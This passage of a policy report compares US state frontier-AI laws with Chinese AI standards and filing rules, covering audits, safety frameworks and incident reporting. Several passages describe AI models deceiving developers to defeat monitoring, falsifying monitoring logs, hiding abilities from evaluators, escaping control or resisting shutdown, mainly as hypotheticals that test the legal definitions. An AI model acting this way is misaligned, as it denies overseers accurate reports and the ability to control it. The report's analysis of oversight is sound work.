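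The Illinois legislation requires the auditor to be independent. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must also be competent, which includes having experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The company must give it access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

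The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend how to improve compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the plan. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the evidence.

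The audit covers compliance with the Illinois law's transparency section, which includes a company's duty to follow its own framework. An auditor that found a company had tested a model for four days after promising ten would have to report the shortfall if it was a material deviation. If the company had promised only four days, the auditor would have no deviation to report, even if it believed four days was far too short.

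A company also chooses its own auditor and can choose a different one the next year. As in financial auditing, an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Illinois reduces the problem by requiring the auditor to disclose its methods and conflicts of interest and the lead auditor to sign the report. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect.

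### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about the people who assess AI systems. Neither obliges an AI developer to hire them.

SB 813 allows assessors with demonstrated expertise in judging the risks of AI models to be designated as independent verification organizations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply, what criteria they must meet, and when it will suspend or remove them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations will report each year on their standards and methods, and on changes to their funding that could affect their independence.

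The law expressly does not require an assessment for developing, deploying or operating a model in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies still have a reason to take part, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed one of the state's standards. The audit does not settle the case, but a good one would give the company better evidence that it had been careful.

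AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires the same agency to open a public registry of them by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is SB 813's term for an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry.

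Of the two states, only Illinois will therefore require audits. It won't run a registry, but California will regulate auditors. A company could use the same auditor under both laws, but the first Illinois auditors may not have had time to apply for a Californian designation, because Illinois audits start on the day of California's deadline for the designation rules.

### TC260's advice for building and running AI

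Framework 1.0's guidelines for developers and service providers focus more on engineering practice than on disclosure. TC260 advised developers to secure the training environment, track versions of their products and datasets, and make sure commercial products can be rolled back to an earlier version. It also advised them to test regularly, set each test's goals and scope beforehand, and use test data from many different situations. Testing should combine manual and automated methods and use sandboxes, isolated environments where a failure does little damage. Developers should then write a detailed test report with a plan for fixing any problems.

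Providers should tell the public what a product can do, what its limits are and who it is for. They should monitor risks in real time, and their contracts should let them end service if a customer misuses it.

Framework 3.0 arranges its guidelines by stage, as 2.0 did. They fill about nine pages of the Chinese text and cover subjects including testing, version rollback, logging and monitoring.

Monitoring, logs and rollback work together when something goes wrong. Suppose a company updates its chatbot and the new version answers questions about toxins that the old one refused. Monitoring might reveal an unusual number of such answers. The logs, which record what the system received and did, would show when the problem began and which accounts had seen the answers. Rollback would let the company restore the old version within minutes while it looked for the cause. It could not undo the answers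 already given, so it does not replace testing before release.

The state laws include none of these measures by name. Under these laws, a company must be able to carry out a rollback only if its frontier AI framework includes it. However, the state laws require large developers to publish a summary of their results, while TC260's test report in Framework 1.0 is an internal document for finding and fixing faults.

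The table shows the position of a large frontier developer. "Absent" means that the text has no such duty or recommendation of its own.

| Measure | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | TC260's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk | Required | Required | Required from 2028 | Absent from 1.0 |
| Publish basic information about each model | Required | Required | Required | Recommended |
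| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Required | Required | Required | Absent from 1.0 |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Required | Required | Required | Absent from 1.0 |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Required | Required | Required | Absent from 1.0 |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | Absent | Required | Required | Absent from 1.0 |
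| Hire an independent auditor every year | Absent | Absent | Required from 2028 | Absent from 1.0 |
| Test regularly, with goals and methods set beforehand | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recommended |
| Keep the ability to restore an earlier version | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recommended |
| Keep logs and monitor the system in use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recommended |

The row on audits needs qualifying because Li Yangchun's account of Framework 3.0 included outside verification, though not a yearly audit that every large developer must pay for.

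### No required level of safety

The state laws require a company to follow its own plan, but they do not set a level of safety that the plan must achieve. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore have different obligations. One company's plan might require strong safeguards if a model helps beginners with a dangerous laboratory procedure, while the other's requires them only if a model can design a new pathogen without help. If both models can help beginners but cannot design a pathogen, the second company can comply with the law without adding the safeguards that the first must add.

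A company can also assess a model, find a serious risk, publish a summary of it and release the model anyway, unless its framework forbids the release. The release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could have prevented such a release.

Companies can also weaken their plans. A company has 30 days after changing its plan to publish the change, so it could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 10 March and publish the new version on 31 March. Until then, it would mislead the public if it described the old rule as still in force. Its transparency report on 10 March would also have to summarise the steps it had taken under the plan.

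One argument for leaving these choices to the companies is that they can update their thresholds as the science improves. There is no agreed method for measuring how much a model raises the risk of a biological attack, and a test written into law in 2025 could be useless by 2027. But companies can also choose thresholds that they do not expect their next model to reach.

### What the published plans contain

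In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published the most detailed assessment of such plans, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

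Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best practices would reach 75 per cent. For risk analysis, even the combined best practices would reach only 39 per cent, which suggests that companies lack good methods for it as well as the will to do it well.

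Their detailed findings correspond closely to subjects that SB 53 lists. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. For measures against loss of control, companies mostly described research directions. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

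The scores need careful interpretation. The criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, so the companies are compared with the group's own idea of a good plan. Nuclear power and aviation also had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may not match what companies do. A company that tested its models thoroughly but promised very little would get a low score.

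A low score also does not mean a company is breaking the law. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it defines its thresholds, but does not require it to set a number for acceptable risk or have a chief risk officer.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent check, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and the French company Mistral an F.

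According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This is some evidence that the laws improve disclosure, though California's influence is hard to separate from that of the European Union, which has its own code of practice for the largest models. Companies that need a starting point can use the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This public-domain sample draws mainly on the European code.

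Some of the fuller documents still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. OpenAI's leadership could override its Safety Advisory Group, and the panel could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without executive approval. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous level. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did.

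### Chinese developers' plans

None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for this part and DeepSeek an F. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the country's regulations. The panel called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

Three companies are a small sample, and some Chinese organisations have done more. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, published a frontier risk management framework with Concordia AI. Companies without a plan may still have safeguards. According to the index, Z.ai has made some useful preparations for incidents, and Alibaba Cloud's model and security teams both do safety work.

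The difference results partly from what each government wants from companies. A Chinese developer that follows official guidance and goes through the state's procedures has little domestic reason to publish its own theory of catastrophic risk, and TC260's 2024 guidelines did not suggest that it should. American companies were already publishing plans for such risks voluntarily before state laws required it. Outsiders therefore have much less information to judge whether a Chinese laboratory tests for weapons assistance or loss of control.

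The state laws could apply to some Chinese companies. For example, SB 53 would require Alibaba to publish a frontier AI framework if it trained a frontier model.

### Whether punishable promises are enough

Supporters of the disclosure approach can reply that it turns voluntary promises into legal duties. Before 2026, a company that skipped a test it had promised mainly risked bad publicity. Now California can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that does not follow its own framework, and according to Morrison Foerster, New York can punish the same breach.

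SB 53 can make commitments in a developer's framework enforceable even when the law itself does not require them. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's framework commits to third-party audits. SB 53 does not require audits, but if Anthropic promised one in its framework and then skipped it, California could treat that as a violation. The duty to publish and justify changes to a framework also addresses a complaint from Stelling and colleagues, who found that outsiders often could not tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise.

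However, vague commitments are almost impossible to violate. A company that writes "We may consider further safeguards as appropriate" could add none and still comply, whereas a promise not to release a model until outside testers have tried for two weeks to defeat its safeguards is easy to check. Stelling and colleagues found vague language in most of the plans, including on decisions as important as pausing development. They also note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

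The threat of penalties could make this worse, since it gives a company's lawyers good reason to replace firm commitments with vague ones. But customers and investors may prefer a company with clear commitments, and the fuller frameworks of 2026 suggest that the law has not simply made companies disclose less. However, those same companies were weakening their promises to pause, which the state laws allow as long as they publish and justify the change.

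New York's requirement for detail could make developers' plans less vague if its regulators are willing to reject plans with almost no content. The Illinois audits could also help, because auditors must explain their methods and would struggle to explain how they checked compliance with a promise that has no definite content.

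## Which Chinese rules are binding, and whether they reach catastrophic risk

No Chinese authority can fine a company for ignoring TC260's framework. But the CAC, which guides TC260's work, enforces binding rules that affect whether a chatbot can launch, how a company labels AI-generated images and how much an operator can be fined after a security failure. None of these rules sets a test for whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control.

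### How advice becomes an obligation

Under China's Standardization Law, companies must comply with mandatory national standards, marked GB, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones, marked GB/T. Standards marked GB/Z are guidance on subjects that are still developing. TC260's secretariat also publishes practice guides, which carry less weight than a national standard. The foreword to TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide on the safe use of AI, describes practice guides as technical documents that publicise standards and give practical guidance.

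A passage in the framework can become an obligation in four steps:

1. TC260 names a risk and a remedy in the framework.
2. It lists the standards it needs in a roadmap and recruits experts to draft them.
3. The drafters publish a text for comment, revise it and send it for technical review, after which the national standards authorities issue it.
4. A mandatory standard then binds companies directly. A recommended one gains force when a regulator cites it in a rule, or uses it to judge whether a company has met a broader legal duty.

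TC260 published its draft roadmap in January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), an annex matches the planned standards to the framework's risk classes. By then TC260 had issued 12 recommended national standards on AI security and was working on six more recommended standards and one mandatory one.

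The roadmap divides application risks into network, physical, cognitive and ethical security. Framework 1.0 treats weapons misuse as a real-world risk and loss of human control as an ethical one, so both fall within the roadmap's classes. But these classes are broad enough that a standard on factory robots would count as physical security and one on biased hiring software as ethical security, so their inclusion does not mean a standard on weapons misuse or loss of control is coming.

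### Labelling, the completed example

Chinese companies must now label AI-generated content, a duty that has passed through every step from the framework to a binding standard. Sheehan and Singer cite it as evidence that the framework leads to such standards.

The labelling duty is older than the framework, however. Rules on "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video) required labels from January 2023, and TC260 issued a practice guide on adding them that August. On 9 September 2024, Framework 1.0 called for regulations and standards on visible and hidden labels. The CAC published draft labelling measures five days later, so it must have written them while TC260 was finishing the framework. It issued the final measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025 with a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025.

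The measures require companies to label content, and the standard sets specific requirements that inspectors can check. For example, the height of the text in a visible label on a picture must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the picture's shorter side. On a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 2,000 high, the letters must be at least 50 pixels tall. Hidden labels go into the file's metadata and identify the company that generated the content.

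Even this rule works imperfectly. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, found that short-video platforms still carried a lot of unlabelled AI content, partly because detecting hidden labels is imprecise and expensive. Metadata also tends to disappear when a platform compresses a file or a user edits it.

The CAC can act quickly on something it already wants, as it did with labelling, which went from draft to enforcement in under a year. But the labelling rules had an existing legal duty to build on and an obvious thing to measure. A rule on weapons assistance would have neither. CAICT gives the use of AI in biological and chemical weapons as an example of an event whose probability is hard to calculate.

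### Standards on agents, weapons and loss of control

Among the subjects with a mandatory standard under way, AI agents are the closest to catastrophic risk. In July 2026 the Standardization Administration ordered work on *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*. In *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, a report from a Chinese telecommunications newspaper, 宜 (2026) names China Mobile, CNCERT/CC and a state electronics standards institute as lead drafters, under the CAC.

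The report lists leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and departures from the user's intent as the problems that prompted the standard. The standard is supposed to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. These aims fit the agent controls in Framework 3.0 well, but the standard covers only products and services offered to the public.

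Project approval is also an early stage. The Standardization Administration of China's official order, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), required the responsible bodies to organise the drafting, collect comments and conduct technical review. The standard does not exist yet, so an agent that disabled its own off switch would not breach it.

Non-binding documents on agents have moved faster. A seven-part series on how agents identify themselves, find each other and call tools came out in June 2026. 祝 (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*, gives its number as GB/Z 185-2026, which makes it guidance. According to etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026), the market regulator plans to convert the part on identity codes into a mandatory standard at a suitable time. Mandatory codes could help investigators trace an agent's actions to a responsible company, but they would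 not stop the agent from acting.

On 1 July, TC260 added its own guidelines on deploying and using agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). Four weeks later it published a draft practice guide on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists identity authentication, access control and secure communication among the draft's subjects.

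| Subject | Document | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | GB 45438-2025 | In effect since September 2025 | Mandatory |
| Generative AI services | GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025 | Recommended, but regulators rely on it for filing |
| Agents offered to the public | Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications | Project approved in July 2026 | Mandatory once issued |
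| Agent identity and connection | GB/Z 185-2026 | Issued in June 2026 | Guidance |
| Agent interaction | TC260 practice guide | Draft, July 2026 | Guidance |
| Weapons misuse | No dedicated standard known | None | None |
| Escape of a model during development | No dedicated standard known | None | None |

The agent work also began before Framework 3.0 came out in September. As with labelling, TC260 was partly collecting projects that other officials had already started. In these two cases, the order was closer to the reverse of the sequence OhmyNews describes, which runs from framework to national standard to sector rules to company practice.

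The policy on agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk is not part of the standards system. The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it in May 2026. The Standard reported that it requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final decision. The policy is an "implementation opinion", a type of document that sets a direction for government departments and contains no fines of its own. It is also partly a plan to promote agents. cnyes' *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展* reports a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for agents and new smart devices by 2027.

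### Filing before a public launch

The most important binding rules for Chinese chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". This means services that can influence what many people think or do, and officials apply it to most public chatbots.

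In practice, a company tests its model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and lists of blocked keywords. It also gives officials access to the service so they can question the model themselves. The national CAC makes the final decision and publishes the names of accepted services. It had accepted 302 by the end of 2024. A company that only builds a product on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration.

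The procedure is called a filing, but it works much like a licence because the company must complete it before launch. Officials have also shown that they will hold products back. According to The Standard, Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, and released several major products once the measures were in force.

The Chinese procedure could stop a model that would help a terrorist, if anyone looked for that ability during the assessment. California and New York have no equivalent, because no official there has to approve a release.

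### What the assessment tests

In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services, which companies used to prepare their filings. The document later became the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025. The standard is voluntary on paper, but because a regulator cites it, a company that ignored it would struggle to complete a mandatory filing.

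The 2024 document lists 31 risks that a company must check for in its training data and its model's answers.

| Class of risk | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state; promoting terrorism |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, sex or age |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; leaking trade secrets |
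| Harm to other people's rights | 7 | Exposing private information; damaging a reputation |
| Unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

None of the 31 entries covers help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of human control. The nearest is the promotion of terrorism, but a model can explain how to grow a pathogen without promoting terrorism. A strict official might still treat such an answer as a danger to national security or as content that other laws prohibit, since the list has entries for both.

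TC260 was aware of the gap. In the document's general provisions, it told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for malicious software and biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test, threshold or reporting duty to this advice.

The pass mark would also be wrong for such dangers. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable, so up to 100 in 1,000 can be bad. This would be a very weak safeguard for weapons, because a determined user needs only one complete set of instructions. It may be reasonable for biased remarks or careless errors, where each answer does limited harm. A separate set of questions that the model should refuse has a pass mark of 95 per cent, which still allows one failure in twenty.

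The filing has some indirect value, because a company that has built filters, tested refusals and set up monitoring for political content can use the same tools to block questions about nerve agents if it chooses. CAICT's survey of industry practice shows a similar imbalance. The Chinese benchmark it describes tests content, data security and ethics, while its examples of tests for severe risks come mainly from American organisations.

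### The amended Cybersecurity Law and Chinese penalties

The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking Chinese law with a provision specifically on AI security. The legislature amended it in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), the amended law incorporates AI provisions and improves coordination with the laws on data security and personal information.

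The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. A company cannot breach the article because its duties fall only on the state. The article gives regulators a basis in national law for later rules on AI, including rules on catastrophic risk, but does not mention weapons or loss of control.

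The amendment works mainly through fines, which apply to network operators generally. An operator that neglects its security duties can be fined 500,000 to 2 million yuan if the failure has serious consequences, such as a large data leak. The fine rises to 2 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million at most) if the consequences are especially serious, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Individual managers can be fined up to 1 million yuan. A similar top range applies to operators that fail to deal with prohibited content, and regulators can also suspend the business or close its website.

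If an escaped agent broke into a power company's systems and caused a blackout, the company could face the highest fine for any failings in its own defences. It is less certain that the agent's developer would be penalised. The law forbids intrusion into other people's networks, but officials would have to decide whether an attack that no employee ordered was the developer's act. The state laws address this more directly by requiring large developers to assess in advance whether their models might carry out such an attack.

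The Interim Measures mostly rely on penalties in other laws. Where those laws provide none, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. For a popular chatbot, a month offline could cost far more than 10 million yuan. The heaviest fines in this group of laws are for misuse of personal data, up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, so a developer could pay more for mishandling customers' records than for a network failure that disabled critical infrastructure.

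Ordinary criminal law also makes it a crime in China, as in California, to release a poison or hack a hospital, whether or not the attacker used a model. These laws punish the attacker but do not require developers to check beforehand what their models can do.

### The state of a general AI law

China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft law for submission to the legislature in its 2023 and 2024 work plans, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislation for the healthy development of AI.

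Official statements in 2026 suggest more legislative activity on AI but don't clearly point to a single statute. In March, the legislature's Standing Committee promised further research on AI legislation (Cao and Jiang, 2026, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*). The State Council's plan called for faster progress and listed data, computing power, algorithms and supply chain security as related subjects (*Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). Global Times reported that Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, also named "comprehensive legislation" on AI as a priority for the year, which could mean one broad law or a coordinated set of narrower ones.

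The Standing Committee passed several new laws at its session in early November, none of them on AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica, a revised Water Law, and amendments to 15 other laws.

Chinese legal scholars have defended the slow pace. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) introduces an interview with Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University. Mondaq's similarly titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* recommends rules for particular sectors first and a national law once conditions are ready. It also recommends giving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment a higher legal rank over the next three to five years. That would strengthen the existing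 procedures without adding weapons or loss of control to what they test.

### Models that the binding rules miss

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory could train a model far above California's computing threshold and use it for a year to write software and design experiments without filing anything under the Measures. The Measures have no equivalent of California's summaries of internal-use risk.

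The exemption matters most for loss of control. If an escape like the one behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during testing at a Chinese laboratory, the filing rules would not apply, nor would the planned agent standard, which would not cover agents used only inside the company. The laboratory would still have ordinary cybersecurity duties and would have to report serious network incidents.

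Ethics review covers some of this work. Measures in force since December 2023 require outside experts to re-examine a list of research project types, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. CAICT also mentions an August 2025 draft on ethics management specifically for AI. A review committee could ask about escape or misuse, but the 2023 list identifies projects by type and sets no capability threshold, so a general-purpose language model with strong knowledge of biology might not match any entry.

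Specialised and exported products fall outside these rules. A model that designs proteins for a few hundred professional customers is unlikely to have "social mobilisation capabilities", although it could be more useful to a weapons maker than any chatbot. A service available only to foreigners is excluded because it does not serve the domestic public.

Chinese rules only partly cover open-weight models. A Chinese company that runs a public chatbot must file for it, so officials will have seen the model in that form. But the filing covers the whole service, including filters that block certain questions before they reach the model, and someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. The Measures apply to service providers and, unlike the state laws, do not clearly cover publishing weights.

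The binding Chinese rules cover many more companies than the American ones because they set no minimum for computing power or revenue. They also begin later in a model's life, once the public can use it. This suits a government whose main concern is what citizens read, but it is a much poorer fit for addressing catastrophic risk.

### A domestic roadmap or an instrument of diplomacy

The framework binds nobody, so its importance depends on whether it predicts binding rules. Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as mainly domestic. They point out that China presented a separate AI cooperation initiative, not the framework, at the United Nations meetings of September 2025. In their view, the framework offers other countries an example to follow but lays no groundwork for a particular international agreement.

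Geopolitechs supports the domestic reading by arguing that, after the generative AI rules, the CAC kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates rather than hurrying to issue more binding law. Geopolitechs also expected a new international body, now called the World AI Cooperation Organization, to represent China abroad while the CAC focused on domestic regulation.

Framework 3.0 blurs that division. In its principle on cooperation, TC260 calls for making full use of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement China's legislature ratified in November 2026. The foreign ministry also immediately used the framework in diplomacy. When reporters asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun about American researchers' warnings, he cited the new version and called for global governance with the United Nations in the main role, according to PTI. OhmyNews notes that the framework's release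 came just before talks between Xi and President Trump.

The timing is weak evidence of the government's motives, because TC260 has released every version at the same annual event. The content is stronger evidence, because a government seeking only prestige abroad would have little reason to write such detailed controls for agents. The draft grading standard is better evidence still, and a clearer case than labelling, because TC260 invited organisations to help write it ten days after publishing version 2.0.

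The framework is a useful guide to coming rules on agents and risk grades, because standards projects on both already have drafters and project numbers. Its passages on weapons and on AI seeking power have no comparable project behind them. They may express real concern, but they deserve much less confidence as predictions of Chinese regulation. A public draft standard that includes a weapons test, or an added category in the filing assessment, would justify more confidence.

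### Whether comparing guidance with statutes is a category mistake

A lawyer could object that TC260's framework and SB 53 shouldn't be compared directly because they have different purposes. TC260's framework resembles NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, while SB 53 resembles China's binding Interim Measures. On this view, comparing Chinese guidance with US statutes makes China look strict on paper and lax in practice.

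The AI Safety Governance Framework recommends using circuit breakers for AI and excluding weapons data from training, but it does not require Chinese developers to do either. The Interim Measures and the Cybersecurity Law are binding, so they are the right rules to compare with the US state laws on what companies must do. They include a check before launch, which the state laws lack, but they do not impose duties on catastrophic risk, as the state laws do.

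The binding rules don't cover every AI risk that Chinese officials have considered. The 31 filing risks leave out AI-assisted weapons and models that resist shutdown, but the framework discusses both in some detail. Officials have so far chosen not to regulate either directly.

The distinction between binding and voluntary rules is also less clear in the US, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow safeguards that they choose themselves. In China, a public body writes the safeguards, but companies can ignore them until a regulator makes them mandatory.

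## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a short list of serious events, called critical safety incidents, to California. New York's RAISE Act uses the same list with a shorter deadline. China has no binding reporting duty specific to AI, but since November 2025 companies there have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, whatever the cause.

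### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California text in AGORA and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
2. harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
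3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The theft of a model is not reportable by itself. If foreign spies copied a laboratory's most capable model and did nothing visible with it, the laboratory would not have to tell either state. The theft would become a critical safety incident if someone used the copy two years later to help poison a water supply and people fell ill. By then the state could no longer help contain the theft, and the laboratory might never learn that its model had been used.

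The item on catastrophic risk is the hardest to trigger, because the definition requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Suppose a terrorist made a nerve agent with a model's expert help, and it could have killed thousands, but the device partly failed and killed 12 people. Read strictly, this item would not apply, because no catastrophic risk materialised if the harm stayed below the threshold. A looser reading would count the 12 deaths as harm from a risk that was catastrophic beforehand. The looser reading better suits the purpose of a reporting law, but a company's lawyers could defend the stricter one.

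Loss of control has a much lower reporting threshold: any bodily injury is enough, even if it is not serious. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot ignored a stop command and the robot broke a worker's wrist, the developer would have to report it, but not if the robot missed the worker. Neither statute defines "loss of control", so it is unclear whether an ordinary software fault that causes the same injury would count.

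Only the item on deception requires no actual harm. It would cover a model that wrote false entries in the log its developer uses to monitor it, provided that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The item exempts only tests designed to elicit deception. This exception makes sense, since laboratories deliberately tempt models to cheat and would do so less if they had to report every model that did. A model that falsified the log during a test of its chemistry knowledge would still be covered.

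The deception must also be "against the frontier developer". A model that hid its abilities from an outside evaluator, or misled a bank that had bought access to it, would not be covered unless it also deceived its developer. In Framework 3.0, TC260 treats the deception of evaluators as a risk in itself.

### How fast a developer must report

California's enacted law gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, so a company that notices a theft a year late still has 15 days. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill instead describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself.

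New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from postponing its report by putting off that determination.

Suppose an engineer finds on the morning of 1 March 2027 that a model working inside the company has falsified a monitoring log, and the company's safety committee confirms the finding on 12 March. If the engineer's evidence was already enough for a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is the morning of 4 March. Counting from the committee's determination would give a deadline of 15 March, but a company that waited for it would be taking a legal risk. California's SB 53 does not define discovery, so its deadline is 16 March if the engineer's finding counts as discovery and 27 March if only the committee's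 confirmation does.

Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then report it to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, rather than to the state office that collects ordinary reports.

The 24-hour rule applies only after a critical safety incident has happened. If a developer noticed that a customer was using its model to plan a gas attack for the next day, none of the four items would apply, because nobody would have been hurt yet and the model would have deceived nobody. Most companies would call the police anyway, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not require it.

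The first report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to.

### Who receives the reports and who can read them

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's go to the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services. In both states, the public can also report incidents. The two offices must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

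In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's office has wider discretion. It can share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, according to a summary of the Act by IRMI, an insurance industry publisher.

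The public cannot request the reports, because both states exempt them from their public records laws. California's legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Each office must instead write a yearly report with anonymous, combined information, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Only a handful of companies train models of this size, so even an anonymous description might identify the company. The offices may therefore decide to publish very little detail.

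In both states, the office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow that document instead. The federal document does not have to require any report to the state. New York requires developers to send its office a copy of whatever they file with federal authorities. SB 53 has no such rule, so California could receive fewer reports than New York about the same companies.

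### Protection for employees who report a danger

A reporting duty depends on the company's willingness to admit that an incident has happened. California therefore protects "covered employees", the people at a frontier developer whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

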